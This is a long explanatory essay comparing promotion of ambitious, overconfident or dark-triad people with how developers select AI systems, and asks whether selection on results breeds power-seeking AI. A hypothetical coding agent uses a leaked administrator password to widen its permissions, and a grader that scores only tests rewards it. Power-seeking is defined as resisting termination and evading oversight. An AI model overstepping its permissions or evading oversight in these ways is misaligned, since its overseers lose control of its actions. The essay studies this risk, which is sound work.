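# What the selection of ambitious people suggests about selecting driven AI systems

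## Ambition, initiative and power-seeking: the terms and the argument

When organizations fill senior posts, they tend to prefer candidates who get results and act without waiting for instructions. Psychologists and economists have studied what other traits come with this choice. Some of their research finds that people who are promoted are, on average, more overconfident, keener on power, or less concerned about others than colleagues who are not.

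Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems also select for initiative and results. They train a system towards some kinds of behaviour and away from others, then decide which version to release. If selecting people this way brings unwelcome traits along with the welcome ones, selecting AI systems this way might too. Finding out whether it does mostly requires evidence, but it also requires clear terms, because everyday speech uses "ambitious", "driven" and "power-hungry" almost interchangeably and the argument depends on distinguishing them.

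### Ambition, initiative and power

Ambition is a lasting wish for higher position, success or influence. People often confuse it with initiative (or drive), which is the behaviour of acting without instructions and persisting through obstacles to finish a task. Frese and Fay (2001), in *Personal Initiative*, describe initiative at work as self-starting, proactive and persistent behaviour. Their interest began when western managers who started operations in eastern Germany after reunification complained that employees there lacked initiative. Frese's group found that the managers were right on average, and that one cause was the jobs themselves, which gave eastern workers less control and less complex work.

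Most of their examples of initiative are small. A university secretary dislikes the travel agency that gives her employer a discount, so she calls other agencies and negotiates a better deal. A factory worker tries to fix a broken machine even though repairs aren't part of the job. People can show this kind of initiative without wanting a promotion, and a manager can spend ten years wanting one without ever doing anything unasked.

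The power motive is narrower than ambition: it is a wish to influence or control other people, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A violinist who wants to be the best in the country is ambitious, but she doesn't need to control anyone. Psychologists would more likely say she has an achievement motive, which *Navigating Motivation* defines as the desire to do something better or more efficiently than before. The power motive also has a defensive side. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* describes the motive as pleasure in influencing others together with displeasure at outside influence on oneself.

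Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019), in *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, split the motive further into three. The dominance motive is a desire to coerce others into doing one's will, the prestige motive is a desire for admiration and respect, mainly for one's skills and knowledge, and the leadership motive is a desire to take responsibility in a group and direct it towards a common goal. All three were strongly related to a general desire for power, but dominance was associated with anger and verbal aggression, while leadership was associated with emotional stability and helping. A hiring committee that knows only that a candidate wants power therefore knows little about which of these motives the candidate has.

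Power-seeking is behaviour by which a person or system acquires influence, resources or permissions beyond what the task or role allows. Someone can have a strong power motive all their life and never act on it outside the rules. Standing for election, for example, expresses the motive but is not power-seeking in this sense.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, define power-seeking in AI systems as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned tasks require. They set out the minimum resources and permissions a task needs, then measure how far the agent exceeded that minimum, regardless of its motives. An agent that legitimately obtains administrator rights its task requires has not sought power. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a narrower definition, which counts only efforts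 to gain or keep power that arise from a problem with the system's objectives. He also points out that a system can go badly wrong without seeking power. His example is a program that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should serve. That is harmful, but the program has not tried to hack into extra computers or to stop anyone from taking it off the grid.

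Power-seeking is hardest to distinguish from initiative, because both go beyond instructions. Frese and Fay describe persistence as getting past technical barriers, colleagues' inertia, and supervisors who dislike subordinates stepping outside their jobs. They note that supervisors often find people with high initiative tiring and may think of them as rebellious. A supervisor's irritation is therefore poor evidence of power-seeking. *Initiative in Work Teams* defines initiative more narrowly, requiring the behaviour to be consistent with the organization's goals and mission. This helps, but it does not settle every case, since a person can take over a colleague's budget with those goals sincerely in mind. It is more useful to ask what kind of barrier the person got past. A bug in a program is only a technical difficulty, whereas a refusal of access usually reflects somebody's decision, and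 whoever goes around it takes that decision away from the person entitled to make it.

### The dark triad and overconfidence

Research on unpleasant but successful people relies heavily on three personality traits that *The Dark Triad of personality* (Paulhus and Williams, 2002) grouped together. Narcissism combines grandiosity, entitlement, dominance and a sense of superiority. Entitlement distinguishes it from high self-esteem. Machiavellianism is the tendency to manipulate people coldly; researchers measure it by asking how far someone agrees with statements drawn from Machiavelli's books. Psychopathy combines impulsivity and thrill-seeking with low empathy and low anxiety. Machiavellianism and psychopathy are easy to confuse because both involve using people. In Paulhus and Williams's data, low anxiety distinguished psychopathy, while people high in Machiavellianism were as anxious as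 anyone else. Narcissists and, to a lesser extent, psychopaths also had an unrealistic view of their own intelligence, while people high in Machiavellianism had a realistic one.

This report uses none of these terms as a diagnosis. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) observe in *Narcissism and Leadership* that researchers usually take their description of narcissism from the psychiatric manual's criteria for a disorder, then study the trait in people without a disorder. In the most common questionnaire, people choose between paired statements, such as liking to be the centre of attention or preferring to blend in with the crowd, and their score is the number of narcissistic statements they choose. Everyone gets a score, and most people score somewhere in the middle.

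Other researchers classify these traits differently. In *Three Nightmare Traits in Leaders*, De Vries (2018) names dishonesty, disagreeableness and carelessness as the core of bad leadership, and argues that they do the most damage in people who are also highly extraverted and not easily frightened or moved. He includes greed and immodesty in dishonesty, and by disagreeableness he mostly means anger and inflexibility. "Disregard for others" is a loose label for what these schemes have in common, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to the others.

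Overconfidence means rating one's own ability, or the accuracy of one's beliefs, higher than the facts support. Confidence alone is not enough: a surgeon who expects to succeed and does succeed is merely right. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had been using the word for three separate things:

- overestimating one's own performance, as when a manager expects to finish a project in six months and needs twelve
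- overplacing oneself relative to others, as when an average manager believes she is in the top tenth
- excessive precision, as when she gives a sales forecast with a range so narrow that the true figure usually falls outside it

People can overestimate their own performance and still underrate themselves relative to others. They tend to do this on difficult tasks and the reverse on easy ones. Overconfidence overlaps with narcissism but is not the same thing. In Paulhus and Williams's sample, narcissists tended to rate their intelligence higher than a test showed, but the relation was weak (a correlation of .24).

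### Rising, leading well, and reading the numbers

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two measures rise and fall together, where 0 means no such pattern. A standard deviation measures how widely a group's scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies of the same question into a single estimate.

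The dark triad illustrates the first of these. In a sample of 245 students, Paulhus and Williams found correlations of .25 to .50 between the three traits. At .50, people who score one standard deviation above average on one trait score, on average, half a standard deviation above average on the other. So the traits tend to occur together, but many people are high in one and ordinary in the rest.

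Many of the correlations in leadership research are smaller than this, which, according to de Vries, may partly reflect disagreement between raters. People's ratings of their own personality correlate with their colleagues' ratings at no more than about .30, and for leadership style the figure is about .25. Correlations between leaders' ratings of their own personality and subordinates' ratings of how they lead can therefore hardly exceed these levels, however strong the true link.

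Leadership emergence is the degree to which others see a person as a leader or choose them as one, often on little information. Leadership effectiveness is how well the person guides a group towards its goals once in the role. A psychologist can study emergence by putting strangers in a discussion without a chairperson and asking them afterwards who led it. Effectiveness takes longer to judge, and studies usually rely on ratings by superiors, subordinates or peers. Grijalva and colleagues attribute the disagreement among earlier studies of narcissism and leadership partly to a failure to separate the two. They also separate leaders' ratings of themselves from other people's ratings of them, because narcissists rate themselves generously.

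### How an AI agent comes about

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. Most current agents are built around a language model. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes how people turn such a model into an agent. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model produces a plan, and software carries out the plan and feeds the results back so the model can adjust its next steps.

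The developer first pretrains the model on an enormous amount of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing, from a technical manual to a villain's monologue. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader, often an automatic test, scores each attempt, and the training process makes behaviour that scored well more likely. The developer usually ends up with several versions, and staff compare them on tests of ability and safety and choose one to release.

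Developers select at two points, and "the pool" can refer to the candidates at either one. When developers choose a version to release, they compare whole models, much as a promotion committee compares whole people. During reinforcement learning, the candidates are different ways a single model might behave, and the scores determine which of them become habits.

### Two pairs with equal scores

Suppose that Ruth and Martin each run a department and get identical results. Ruth cares about the work, while Martin wants good results so that he will be promoted. A committee that looks only at the results cannot tell them apart. The difference would show only if what was best for the work was bad for their careers. For example, if a proposed merger would serve customers better but abolish the department head's job, Ruth would have reason to support it, whereas Martin would have reason to oppose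 it.

Martin is ambitious, but he may not have a power motive, because he might want the higher salary and have no interest in directing people. He is not power-seeking as long as he competes for the post in the ordinary way, but he would be if he started approving another department's expenses.

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, each have to get a broken program to pass its tests, and both succeed. Agent A reads the error message after each failed fix and passes the tests on its ninth attempt, staying within its permissions throughout. Agent B tries to use a server that refuses it access. It finds an administrator's password that someone left in a file, uses it to widen its own permissions, and finishes the task. By the measure of Azarm and colleagues, agent A's excess is zero, and agent B's is all the access it gained beyond what the task needed. Both agents persisted through obstacles.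 A developer who scored only the tests would reward them equally, and reinforcement learning on those scores would make both ways of working more likely.

Ruth and Martin behave alike but have different motives, so their records so far would not help the committee tell them apart. Agents A and B behave differently, and anyone who read agent B's log would see what happened. A trait can therefore be "hard to see" either because it has left no trace yet or because nobody has looked at the trace it left. An AI system could also resemble Martin. Its log would look like agent A's as long as staying within its permissions earned good scores, but the system would exceed those permissions when the situation changed.

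### The argument

With these terms in place, the reasoning from ambitious people to AI systems goes as follows.

1. Selectors reward initiative and results.
2. Among candidates, the traits that produce initiative and results go with wanting power, overconfidence or disregard for others.
3. Selectors do not see these companion traits, or do not screen them out.
4. AI developers select in a similar way.
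5. Among AI systems, too, the companion traits go with initiative and results, and they are hard to see.

Therefore the AI systems that developers select will be more power-seeking than the candidates from which developers drew them.

The argument relies on what geneticists call a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selecting on another trait that goes with it. A breeder who picks only the largest animals will also unintentionally change any traits that tend to accompany size. Premise 3 matters because a selector who could see the accompanying trait and marked candidates down for it could cancel or even reverse the effect.

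Premises 1 to 3 are about people, and the conclusion about AI needs only the first of them, which explains what premise 4 means by "a similar way". Otherwise, the conclusion depends on premises 4 and 5. The research on people (premises 2 and 3) is a reason to take premise 5 seriously. But premise 5 could be false even if that research is right, because the traits might go together in people for reasons that apply only to people. Premise 5 could also be true for other reasons even if the research is wrong. For example, Carlsmith mentions in passing that a system might come to value power for its own sake because having power went with good performance during training. More often, he and others argue that power is useful for nearly any objective, which would make it what Tarsney calls a convergent instrumental goal.

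Premise 2 also lists three accompanying traits, while the conclusion mentions only power-seeking. Evidence that promotion favours overconfident people would show that selection can bring in an unintended trait, but not that it brings in power-seeking.

The argument's modest conclusion is that selected systems are more power-seeking than the pool they came from. It is easily confused with a stronger conclusion, that most selected systems seek power. A calculation with made-up figures shows the difference. Suppose that initiative and a tendency to seek power correlate at .30 among the candidates, that 5 candidates in 100 have enough of the tendency to count as power-seeking, and that a selector takes the top tenth on initiative. If both traits follow bell curves, the selected group averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the pool on initiative, and so about 0.30 × 1.75, or 0.53, standard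 deviations above it on the tendency to seek power. About 12 in 100 of the selected candidates would then count as power-seeking. In this example the modest conclusion is true, because the share has more than doubled, but the strong one is false, because 88 in 100 still do not seek power. Selecting only the top hundredth would raise the share to about 19 in 100.

The strong conclusion depends heavily on the pool of candidates. If 60 in 100 already sought power, most selected systems could be power-seeking even if selection contributed nothing. Establishing the conclusion would require evidence of how common power-seeking is, which a correlation cannot provide.

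Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws a similar distinction in the wider debate about AI risk. He separates three claims: (1) power would help many agents reach their goals, (2) many agents will pursue it, and (3) they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He thinks the leading arguments do not establish the third claim. Tarsney, who defends a version of the first, argues that without knowing what an agent ultimately values, we cannot always tell which of two options gives it more power. "More power-seeking" therefore needs a measure, and a workable one is whether an agent goes beyond the permissions its task needs. By that measure, a coding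 agent that uses one password it should have left alone has sought power, so even the strong conclusion is still far weaker than Thorstad's third claim.

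## Why promotion on results favours overconfident people

Economists have worked out the link with promotion more exactly for overconfidence than for the other companion traits in premise 2. *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models a company whose board reasons correctly and wants only to raise the company's value for its shareholders. In this model, even such a board promotes overconfident managers to chief executive more often than other managers.

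### How the promotion tournament works

In a promotion tournament, several candidates compete and the one with the best observed results gets the higher post. Goel and Thakor's version runs like this:

1. The board wants the ablest manager but does not know how able each one is.
2. Each manager runs a project and chooses how risky to make it. A riskier project has a wider range of possible outcomes, good and bad. Nobody else sees how much risk the manager took.
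3. The board sees how the projects turned out, estimates each manager's ability from the outcome, and promotes the manager with the best result.
4. The managers know this, so they all take more risk than they would if no promotion were at stake. Coming second is worth no more than coming last, while a spectacular success wins the job.
5. Dislike of risk still holds the managers back to some extent. It holds an overconfident manager back less, because he underestimates how risky his project is. He therefore takes the most risk.
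6. His results are the most spread out. He fails badly more often than his colleagues, but he also has the best result more often, and only the best result counts.

This is overconfidence in the sense of excessive precision. The manager need not think he is cleverer than his rivals.

The board makes no mistake in any of these steps. Managers with better results are more able on average, so passing over the winner would mean choosing someone with lower expected ability. The board may know that overconfident managers win more than their share, but it cannot see who took which risks, so it cannot tell whether a particular winner is careful and able or took a big risk and got lucky.

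Real selectors are probably worse at this than the board in the model. *Inflated Applicants* (Swift, Moore and colleagues, 2013) examined admission and promotion decisions using archival data and experiments with experienced professionals. Candidates from universities with lenient grading, or from forgiving business environments, were more likely to be admitted or promoted than equally skilled peers. The professionals treated high results as a sign of high ability, without allowing for how easy they had been to achieve. Selectors who overlook differences in grading also seem unlikely to account for risks they never saw.

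The model also differs slightly from premise 2, which says that overconfidence goes with initiative and results among the candidates. In a promotion tournament it doesn't have to. Even if bold and careful managers were equally able and hard-working, the bold ones would win more often, because taking more risk makes an outstanding result more likely.

### Ten candidates, then a hundred

Suppose ten equally able candidates compete for one promotion that goes to whoever has the best result, and their results differ only by luck. The results follow bell curves with the same average, but the standard deviation is 1 for nine of the candidates and 1.5 for the tenth, who takes more risk. If all ten were alike, each would win 10% of the time. Instead, the tenth candidate wins about 18% of the time and each of the others about 9%.

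With n candidates, the bold one's chance of winning is

P = ∫ φ(z) Φ(1.5z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

In this formula, z is the bold candidate's luck, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, which measures how likely that luck is. Luck of z gives her a result of 1.5z. Φ(1.5z) is the chance that one ordinary candidate does worse than that, and raising it to the power n − 1 gives the chance that all of them do. The integral averages this chance over every possible amount of luck, weighted by how likely each amount is.

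When a bold candidate competes against one equally able rival, each wins half the time. Among ten equally able candidates, a single bold one is about twice as likely to win as any one of the others. Among 100, she is more than five times as likely, winning about 5.4% of the time while each of the others wins just under 1%.

The bold candidate's advantage grows with the size of the field because a larger field raises the score needed to win. The best of nine ordinary candidates typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 99 about 2.5. An ordinary candidate scores above 2.5 about 0.6% of the time, whereas the bold one does so about 4.8% of the time. Harder selection therefore favours risk-taking more. If ten of the hundred candidates are bold, the same proportion as before, one of them wins about 42% of the time, compared with 18% when there was one bold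 candidate among ten.

The bold candidate's chance of coming last is raised by exactly as much as the chance of coming first. But a company that looks only at the people it promoted will not notice this, because the bold candidates who failed are not among them.

Boldness can even make up for lower ability. If the bold candidate's average result were lower than the other candidates' by half of their standard deviation, she would still win about 11% of the time in a field of ten, slightly more often than each of her rivals. In a field of 100, she would win about 2.7% of the time, nearly three times as often as each rival.

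*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models a more general case, in which organizations compete for first place. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) explains that as the number of competitors grows, average performance matters less, and in the limit the winner is likely to be whoever has the most variable results. It adds that weak competitors therefore have a reason to gamble deliberately, since they could not otherwise finish first. So a board that promotes on results will tend to get people who took large risks, but not all of them will be overconfident, because some will have known the odds and decided that a long shot was their best chance.

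### When the very best result is a warning

In Goel and Thakor's model, the board can rely on better results to indicate abler managers. In *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) showed that better results can stop indicating greater ability at the highest levels of performance.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that candidates' ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that each result is ability plus luck. Luck has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the nine in ten candidates who are careful, and 2 for the remaining tenth, who take big risks. The board sees only the results. Average ability is about 1.4 among candidates who score 2 and about 1.6 among those who score 3, but it drops to about 1.1 among those who score 4. Careful candidates almost never score 4, so nearly nine in ten of the people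 who do are risk-takers, and most of their score is luck. A board that knew these figures would choose a candidate who scored 3 over one who scored 4.

In Denrell and Liu's own model, luck affects some competitors' results more than others' because success makes further success more likely. Liu and Tsay illustrate this with pop music, where an early burst of attention can make a song far more successful than its quality warrants. In a study of 8,297 acts on the main American singles chart between 1980 and 2008, acts that reached the top 20 charted between about 40 and 45, on average, with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single, so a record company that wanted lasting talent would have done better to sign those acts.

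The problem can get worse when an organization selects repeatedly. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated 50 companies, each equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A company's performance was its skill plus an amount of luck that it kept for life. In every period, newcomers replaced the worst-performing tenth. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled companies rose and stayed high. When extreme luck was much more common than in a bell curve, the share rose at first but then fell back towards one half, because only companies with extreme scores survived that long, and those scores came from luck.

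The decline disappeared when the companies drew new luck in every period, because each period then tested skill separately. A manager's career can resemble either version. If a lucky first posting brings her a better team and an easier second posting, ten years of good results may be little better evidence of her skill than one good result. Ten years of good results across unrelated jobs are much stronger evidence.

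### Winning by working harder

Overconfidence can also lead to promotion in ways that don't involve risk. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2025), in *Overconfidence and Gender Gaps in Career Outcomes*, modelled two workers competing for one higher post. They were studying how men's greater average overconfidence might affect pay and promotion, but the mechanism applies to anyone. Both workers' abilities come from the same distribution, but one overestimates himself because he wrongly believes his comes from a better one.

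In the model, output is effort multiplied by ability, so an abler person achieves more in an hour's work. The overconfident worker therefore overestimates what his effort achieves and works harder, which also teaches him more. His rival sees that she is now less likely to win and works slightly less. The company then promotes whoever it expects to be more productive, counting both ability and what each has learned on the job.

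In one of their numerical examples, the overconfident worker expects to win about 70% of the time but wins 53.2% of the time. His expected ability when he wins is 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.677 for his rival when she wins. This is because his extra training lets him win with slightly less ability than she has, while she can win only if her ability exceeds his by enough to make up for that training.

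Yet promoting him does not leave the company worse off, because his expected productivity when promoted is slightly higher than hers (1.305 against 1.294). What he has learned outweighs his shortfall in ability. In Goel and Thakor's tournament, by contrast, the overconfident manager's extra wins come from luck he may not have again.

The effect in this model is small and depends on assuming that effort and ability multiply each other. When Bastani and colleagues let effort substitute for ability instead, both workers tried equally hard and the overconfident one had no advantage. When they made learning on the job less important, the overconfident worker's chance of winning fell to 51.1%, and his overconfidence left him worse off than if he had judged himself correctly, because the burden of the extra effort outweighed what he gained from it.

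### Which executives become chief executive

To test any of this in real companies, researchers must measure confidence before the promotion, since running a company might itself make people overconfident. In *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014) measured it using stock options. An option lets an executive buy shares in her company at a fixed price, so it becomes valuable when the share price rises well above that. Her salary and career already depend on the company, so a cautious executive would cash in a valuable option early and put the money elsewhere, while one with great faith in the company would hold on. The researchers scored each executive by how valuable her uncashed options were relative to the share price.

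The study covered 3,188 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2011, mostly at large and mid-sized American companies. In 1,906 of them the company promoted an insider, usually from about four candidates with enough data to compare. The researchers compared each winner only with colleagues at the same company, and allowed for differences in position, pay, shareholding and age. An executive who scored one standard deviation higher on confidence was 4.6 percentage points more likely to get the job. With four candidates, that is a rise from 25% to nearly 30%. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at the three or five best-paid executives, and when they left out people who had joined in the previous few years.

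When the researchers allowed the relationship between confidence and promotion to be a curve instead of a straight line, they found signs that very high confidence reduces an executive's chances.

Holding on to options is an imperfect measure of overconfidence. An executive might keep hers because she has good private information about the company, although Banerjee and colleagues point to earlier evidence that overconfident chief executives tend to lose money this way. She might also keep them because she has reason to expect the top job, or because selling would look disloyal while the board is deciding. In either of those last two cases, the prospect of promotion would explain her apparent confidence, rather than her confidence explaining the promotion. Faith in one's company is also different from underestimating the risk of one's projects. The study is therefore decent evidence that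 confident executives rise, but much weaker evidence for the mechanism Goel and Thakor describe. It also starts with people who are already senior executives, so it leaves out any difference in who sought such posts.

The boards' reasons seem to have been mixed. Slow-growing, low-risk companies with little innovation were more likely to favour confident executives, which would make sense if their boards wanted a bolder strategy. But so were companies that had made many acquisitions and companies whose directors were busy with other posts or well protected from removal. Larger companies also favoured confident executives, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest this may be because luck is harder to distinguish from skill in a large, complicated organization. That would fit the tournament model, though large companies might also be the sort that need major changes.

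### The Peter Principle is a different problem

People often explain bad bosses by the Peter Principle, which says that employees rise until they reach a job they cannot do. Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull set it out in a satirical book in 1969. Economists usually use the term more precisely, to mean that companies promote people who excel in their present job over people who would make better managers.

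Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested this on 38,843 sales workers at 131 American companies, 1,553 of whom became managers. They judged each manager by how much workers' sales rose or fell when those workers moved to that manager from another. This avoids crediting managers for inheriting a strong team.

Better salespeople were more likely to become managers, but they were worse managers. NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018) summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered 214 companies. It reports that a worker who doubled her sales was 14.3% more likely than usual to be promoted. Among new managers, having sold twice as much before promotion was associated with a 7.5% fall in their subordinates' sales.

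The second finding could arise even if companies chose well, because a poor seller who gets promoted must have impressed someone in another way, and so may well be an unusually good manager. Benson and colleagues therefore focused on borderline workers, who became managers only because their company happened to be promoting many people that month. Among these, too, the better sellers made worse managers, which means that companies were accepting less managerial ability from their top sellers. The researchers estimated that promoting people purely for their managerial potential would have raised average managerial quality by 30%.

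The Peter Principle and Goel and Thakor's tournament describe different problems with promotion, and a company can suffer from both. The Peter Principle fills management with people who have the wrong skills. A star seller's results may be entirely genuine, but they are evidence that she can sell, and managing requires different skills. Even if the board could see every risk she had ever taken, it would learn nothing about whether she can coach a team. In the tournament, the board is looking for the right quality but can't see the risks behind the results, so it promotes people who misjudge risk.

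Benson and colleagues found that salespeople who had shared more of their sales with coworkers made better managers, yet companies did not consistently promote them. This could partly reflect character, since the stereotypical "lone wolf" salesperson is self-confident and keeps leads to himself. But some workers share few sales because of how their company assigns the work, and the researchers could not determine why experience of collaboration helps.

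Companies may also knowingly accept worse managers, because the hope of promotion motivates everyone who sells and sales figures are harder to manipulate than a record of teamwork. Consistent with this, companies gave sales less weight in promotions if they already tied pay strongly to performance, or if their managers led large teams and could therefore do more damage.

### What moderate overconfidence is good for

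Goel and Thakor do not conclude that boards should avoid overconfident people, because overconfidence can offset a chief executive's caution. Chief executives are often more cautious than shareholders would like. For example, a project might have an even chance of gaining $30 million or losing $20 million. It gains $5 million on average, so shareholders who have spread their money over many companies would want it. A chief executive whose job and savings depend on this one company might refuse it. If she underestimates the risk and expects either a gain of $15 million or a loss of $5 million, the average is still $5 million, but the project looks safe enough for her to accept, and the shareholders benefit.

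This works only up to a point. A very overconfident chief executive relies too heavily on what she already knows, spends too little on learning more, and accepts projects that lose money on average. Boards in the model therefore dismiss chief executives who are far too confident, as well as those who are far too timid. *CEO Optimism and Forced Turnover* (Campbell and colleagues, 2011) found that highly overconfident chief executives do face a greater risk of dismissal.

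Studies of companies have also found benefits from overconfidence. Galasso and Simcoe (2011), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, found that companies with overconfident chief executives produced more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, also found more patents and more innovation for each dollar of research spending, but only in innovative industries. However, several studies that Banerjee and colleagues review link overconfident chief executives to more acquisitions and to losses for shareholders.

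They found that companies that promoted a confident insider did not, on average, become more or less valuable than companies that promoted someone else. Large, low-risk companies that promoted one did gain value, apparently because of the new chief executives' investments. One would expect too much caution to be the bigger problem at these companies. Riskier and less mature companies also promoted confident people, but without any significant gain in value.

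## Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism: who rises and who leads well

Goel and Thakor's promotion tournament favours people who misjudge risk. Such people need not be vain or callous, so the claim in premise 2 that disregard for others also goes with initiative and results needs separate evidence. Most of that evidence comes from studies of the dark triad (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism), in which psychologists compare people's questionnaire scores with whether they become leaders, lead well or misbehave at work.

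### Narcissists make a good first impression

People tend to choose leaders who match their idea of a leader, and narcissists match it well at first. Grijalva and colleagues note that narcissists tend to dress well, move with assurance and make people laugh. In one study they cite, managers held a discussion without an appointed leader, and even independent experts with at least 20 hours' training in rating people tended to see the narcissists emerge as leaders.

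The good first impression that narcissists make can wear off. In a 1998 study, Paulhus had groups meet for discussions over several weeks. Members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but as hostile, arrogant and cold by the end.

Grijalva and colleagues combined 18 samples totalling 3,131 people and found that narcissism correlated .16 with leadership emergence, after they adjusted the raw average of .12 to allow for errors in questionnaires and ratings. The correlation was .18 when the raters had known the person for less than a week and .09 when they had known them longer. That fits what Paulhus saw, but only five samples covered longer acquaintance, and the two figures' margins of error overlap.

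Twelve of the 18 samples were undergraduates, and most of the studies used exercises such as leaderless discussions. Among working adults the correlation was .12. A board choosing a finance director usually knows the internal candidates well, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to promotion than .16.

Selectors may be responding to extraversion rather than to narcissism itself. Narcissists tend to be extraverted (outgoing, energetic and assertive), and extraverts often become leaders. Narcissism correlates .55 with extraversion, which correlates .33 with leadership emergence. If narcissists rose only because they were extraverted, narcissism would correlate with emergence at about .55 × .33, or .18, slightly more than it actually does. When Grijalva and colleagues held extraversion constant, in effect comparing equally extraverted people, the link between narcissism and emergence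 fell to −.03, practically zero.

The link can still do harm. Because the two traits go together, a committee that favours outgoing candidates without considering narcissism will appoint more narcissists than it would by drawing lots, which is a correlated response. The finding suggests that the committee could avoid much of this effect by giving less weight to how outgoing candidates are. But it needs careful reading, because psychologists count assertiveness as part of extraversion and dominance as part of narcissism, so holding extraversion constant also removes part of narcissism itself.

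### Narcissists lead about as well as other people

Across 32 samples with 5,593 people, Grijalva and colleagues found a correlation of .03 between narcissism and leadership effectiveness, which they could not distinguish from zero. They had expected narcissists to be worse leaders. The correlation was .04 when supervisors rated the leaders, .02 when peers did and .12 when subordinates did. It was .29 when leaders rated themselves, so a company that relied on self-assessments would wrongly conclude that narcissists were its better leaders.

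A correlation can average near zero and still differ between workplaces. Grijalva and colleagues estimated that the true correlation mostly lies between −.15 and .20, depending on the setting. The average can also be near zero because the relationship is curved. If moderately narcissistic leaders did best and those at both extremes did worse, a straight line through the data would be nearly flat.

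They looked for such a curve in six samples totaling 1,713 working adults whose supervisors had rated their leadership. In all six, the best leaders tended to be in the middle, though the curve was statistically significant in only two. The combined effect was −.06 (negative means an inverted U). The curve therefore accounts for about 0.4% of the differences in effectiveness, which is the square of that figure. All six samples came from Hogan Assessment Systems, a company that develops personality tests and employed one of the researchers.

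Their explanation is that mild and extreme narcissism show up as different behaviour. Many people, including some who are barely narcissistic, agree that they have a natural talent for influencing others, and believing this may well make someone a better leader. Only people with high scores tend to agree that they show off whenever they get the chance. The pattern resembles the case for moderate overconfidence in chief executives, but the effect is too small to be much use in choosing between two candidates.

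### Psychopathy and boldness

Researchers who study psychopathy at work usually divide it into three parts. *No, we're not all working for a bunch of psychopaths* (2018), an Iowa State University press release that Medical Xpress republished, lists them as boldness (dominance over other people), disinhibition (impulsivity) and meanness (lack of empathy). Someone can be high in one and average in the others.

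*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective at leading. Psychopathic tendencies had a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire people and care about their development.

Among men, psychopathic tendencies were weakly associated with becoming a leader and even with being rated effective. Among women, they were almost unrelated to becoming a leader and were associated with poor ratings. Harms attributes the difference to raters excusing behaviour in men that they punish in women. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the ratings whether the men and women behaved alike. According to the press release, the effectiveness ratings also included some self-ratings, which may be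 too high for leaders who think highly of themselves.

A large survey suggests that fearless dominance, which is close to boldness, is the part of psychopathy that most helps people rise. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* compared the psychopathy scores of 3,387 people with the number of leadership positions they had held. The correlation was .13 for psychopathy as a whole, .15 for fearless dominance, .09 for self-centred impulsivity and only .05 for coldheartedness.

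However, fearless dominance correlated .53 with coldheartedness in the same survey. If organizations chose people only for fearless dominance, coldheartedness should correlate with leadership at about .15 × .53, or .08, slightly more than the survey found. As with narcissism and extraversion, organizations can select for the unwelcome trait without preferring it.

Landay and Harms suggest in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that some psychopathic tendency may help a leader, because bold people can make hard decisions when others are afraid to. Their meta-analysis did find small curves of this kind, with effectiveness peaking at moderate levels of psychopathy. But *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness*, which tested the idea on samples of 178 and 668 leader-subordinate pairs, found little support for a curve. It reports instead that the different parts of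 psychopathy had different effects. If boldness helps and meanness harms, it makes little sense to advise a company to look for a moderate total score, which could belong to a bold, kind person or a timid, cruel one.

The harm may also depend on how much power the leader has. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023) describes a study in which employees rated their teams' performance. Among employees whose leaders had a lot of power, those with mean leaders rated their teams lower than the others did. Employees who dislike their boss may mark the team down just for that. If the finding is right, though, a mean person's record in a junior post will understate the damage they could do in a senior one.

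### Ordinary performance, more misconduct

*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) covered workers in general, not only leaders. It combined 245 samples totalling 43,907 people, and analysed job performance separately from misconduct such as theft, sabotage and abuse of colleagues. *Dark Triad traits and workplace bullying* (Sui, Malik and colleagues, 2026) combined nine studies of people who bully others at work. The correlations were as follows.

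| Trait | Job performance (O'Boyle and colleagues) | Misconduct (O'Boyle and colleagues) | Bullying others (Sui and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −.07 | .25 | .35 |
| Narcissism | −.03 | .43 | .40 |
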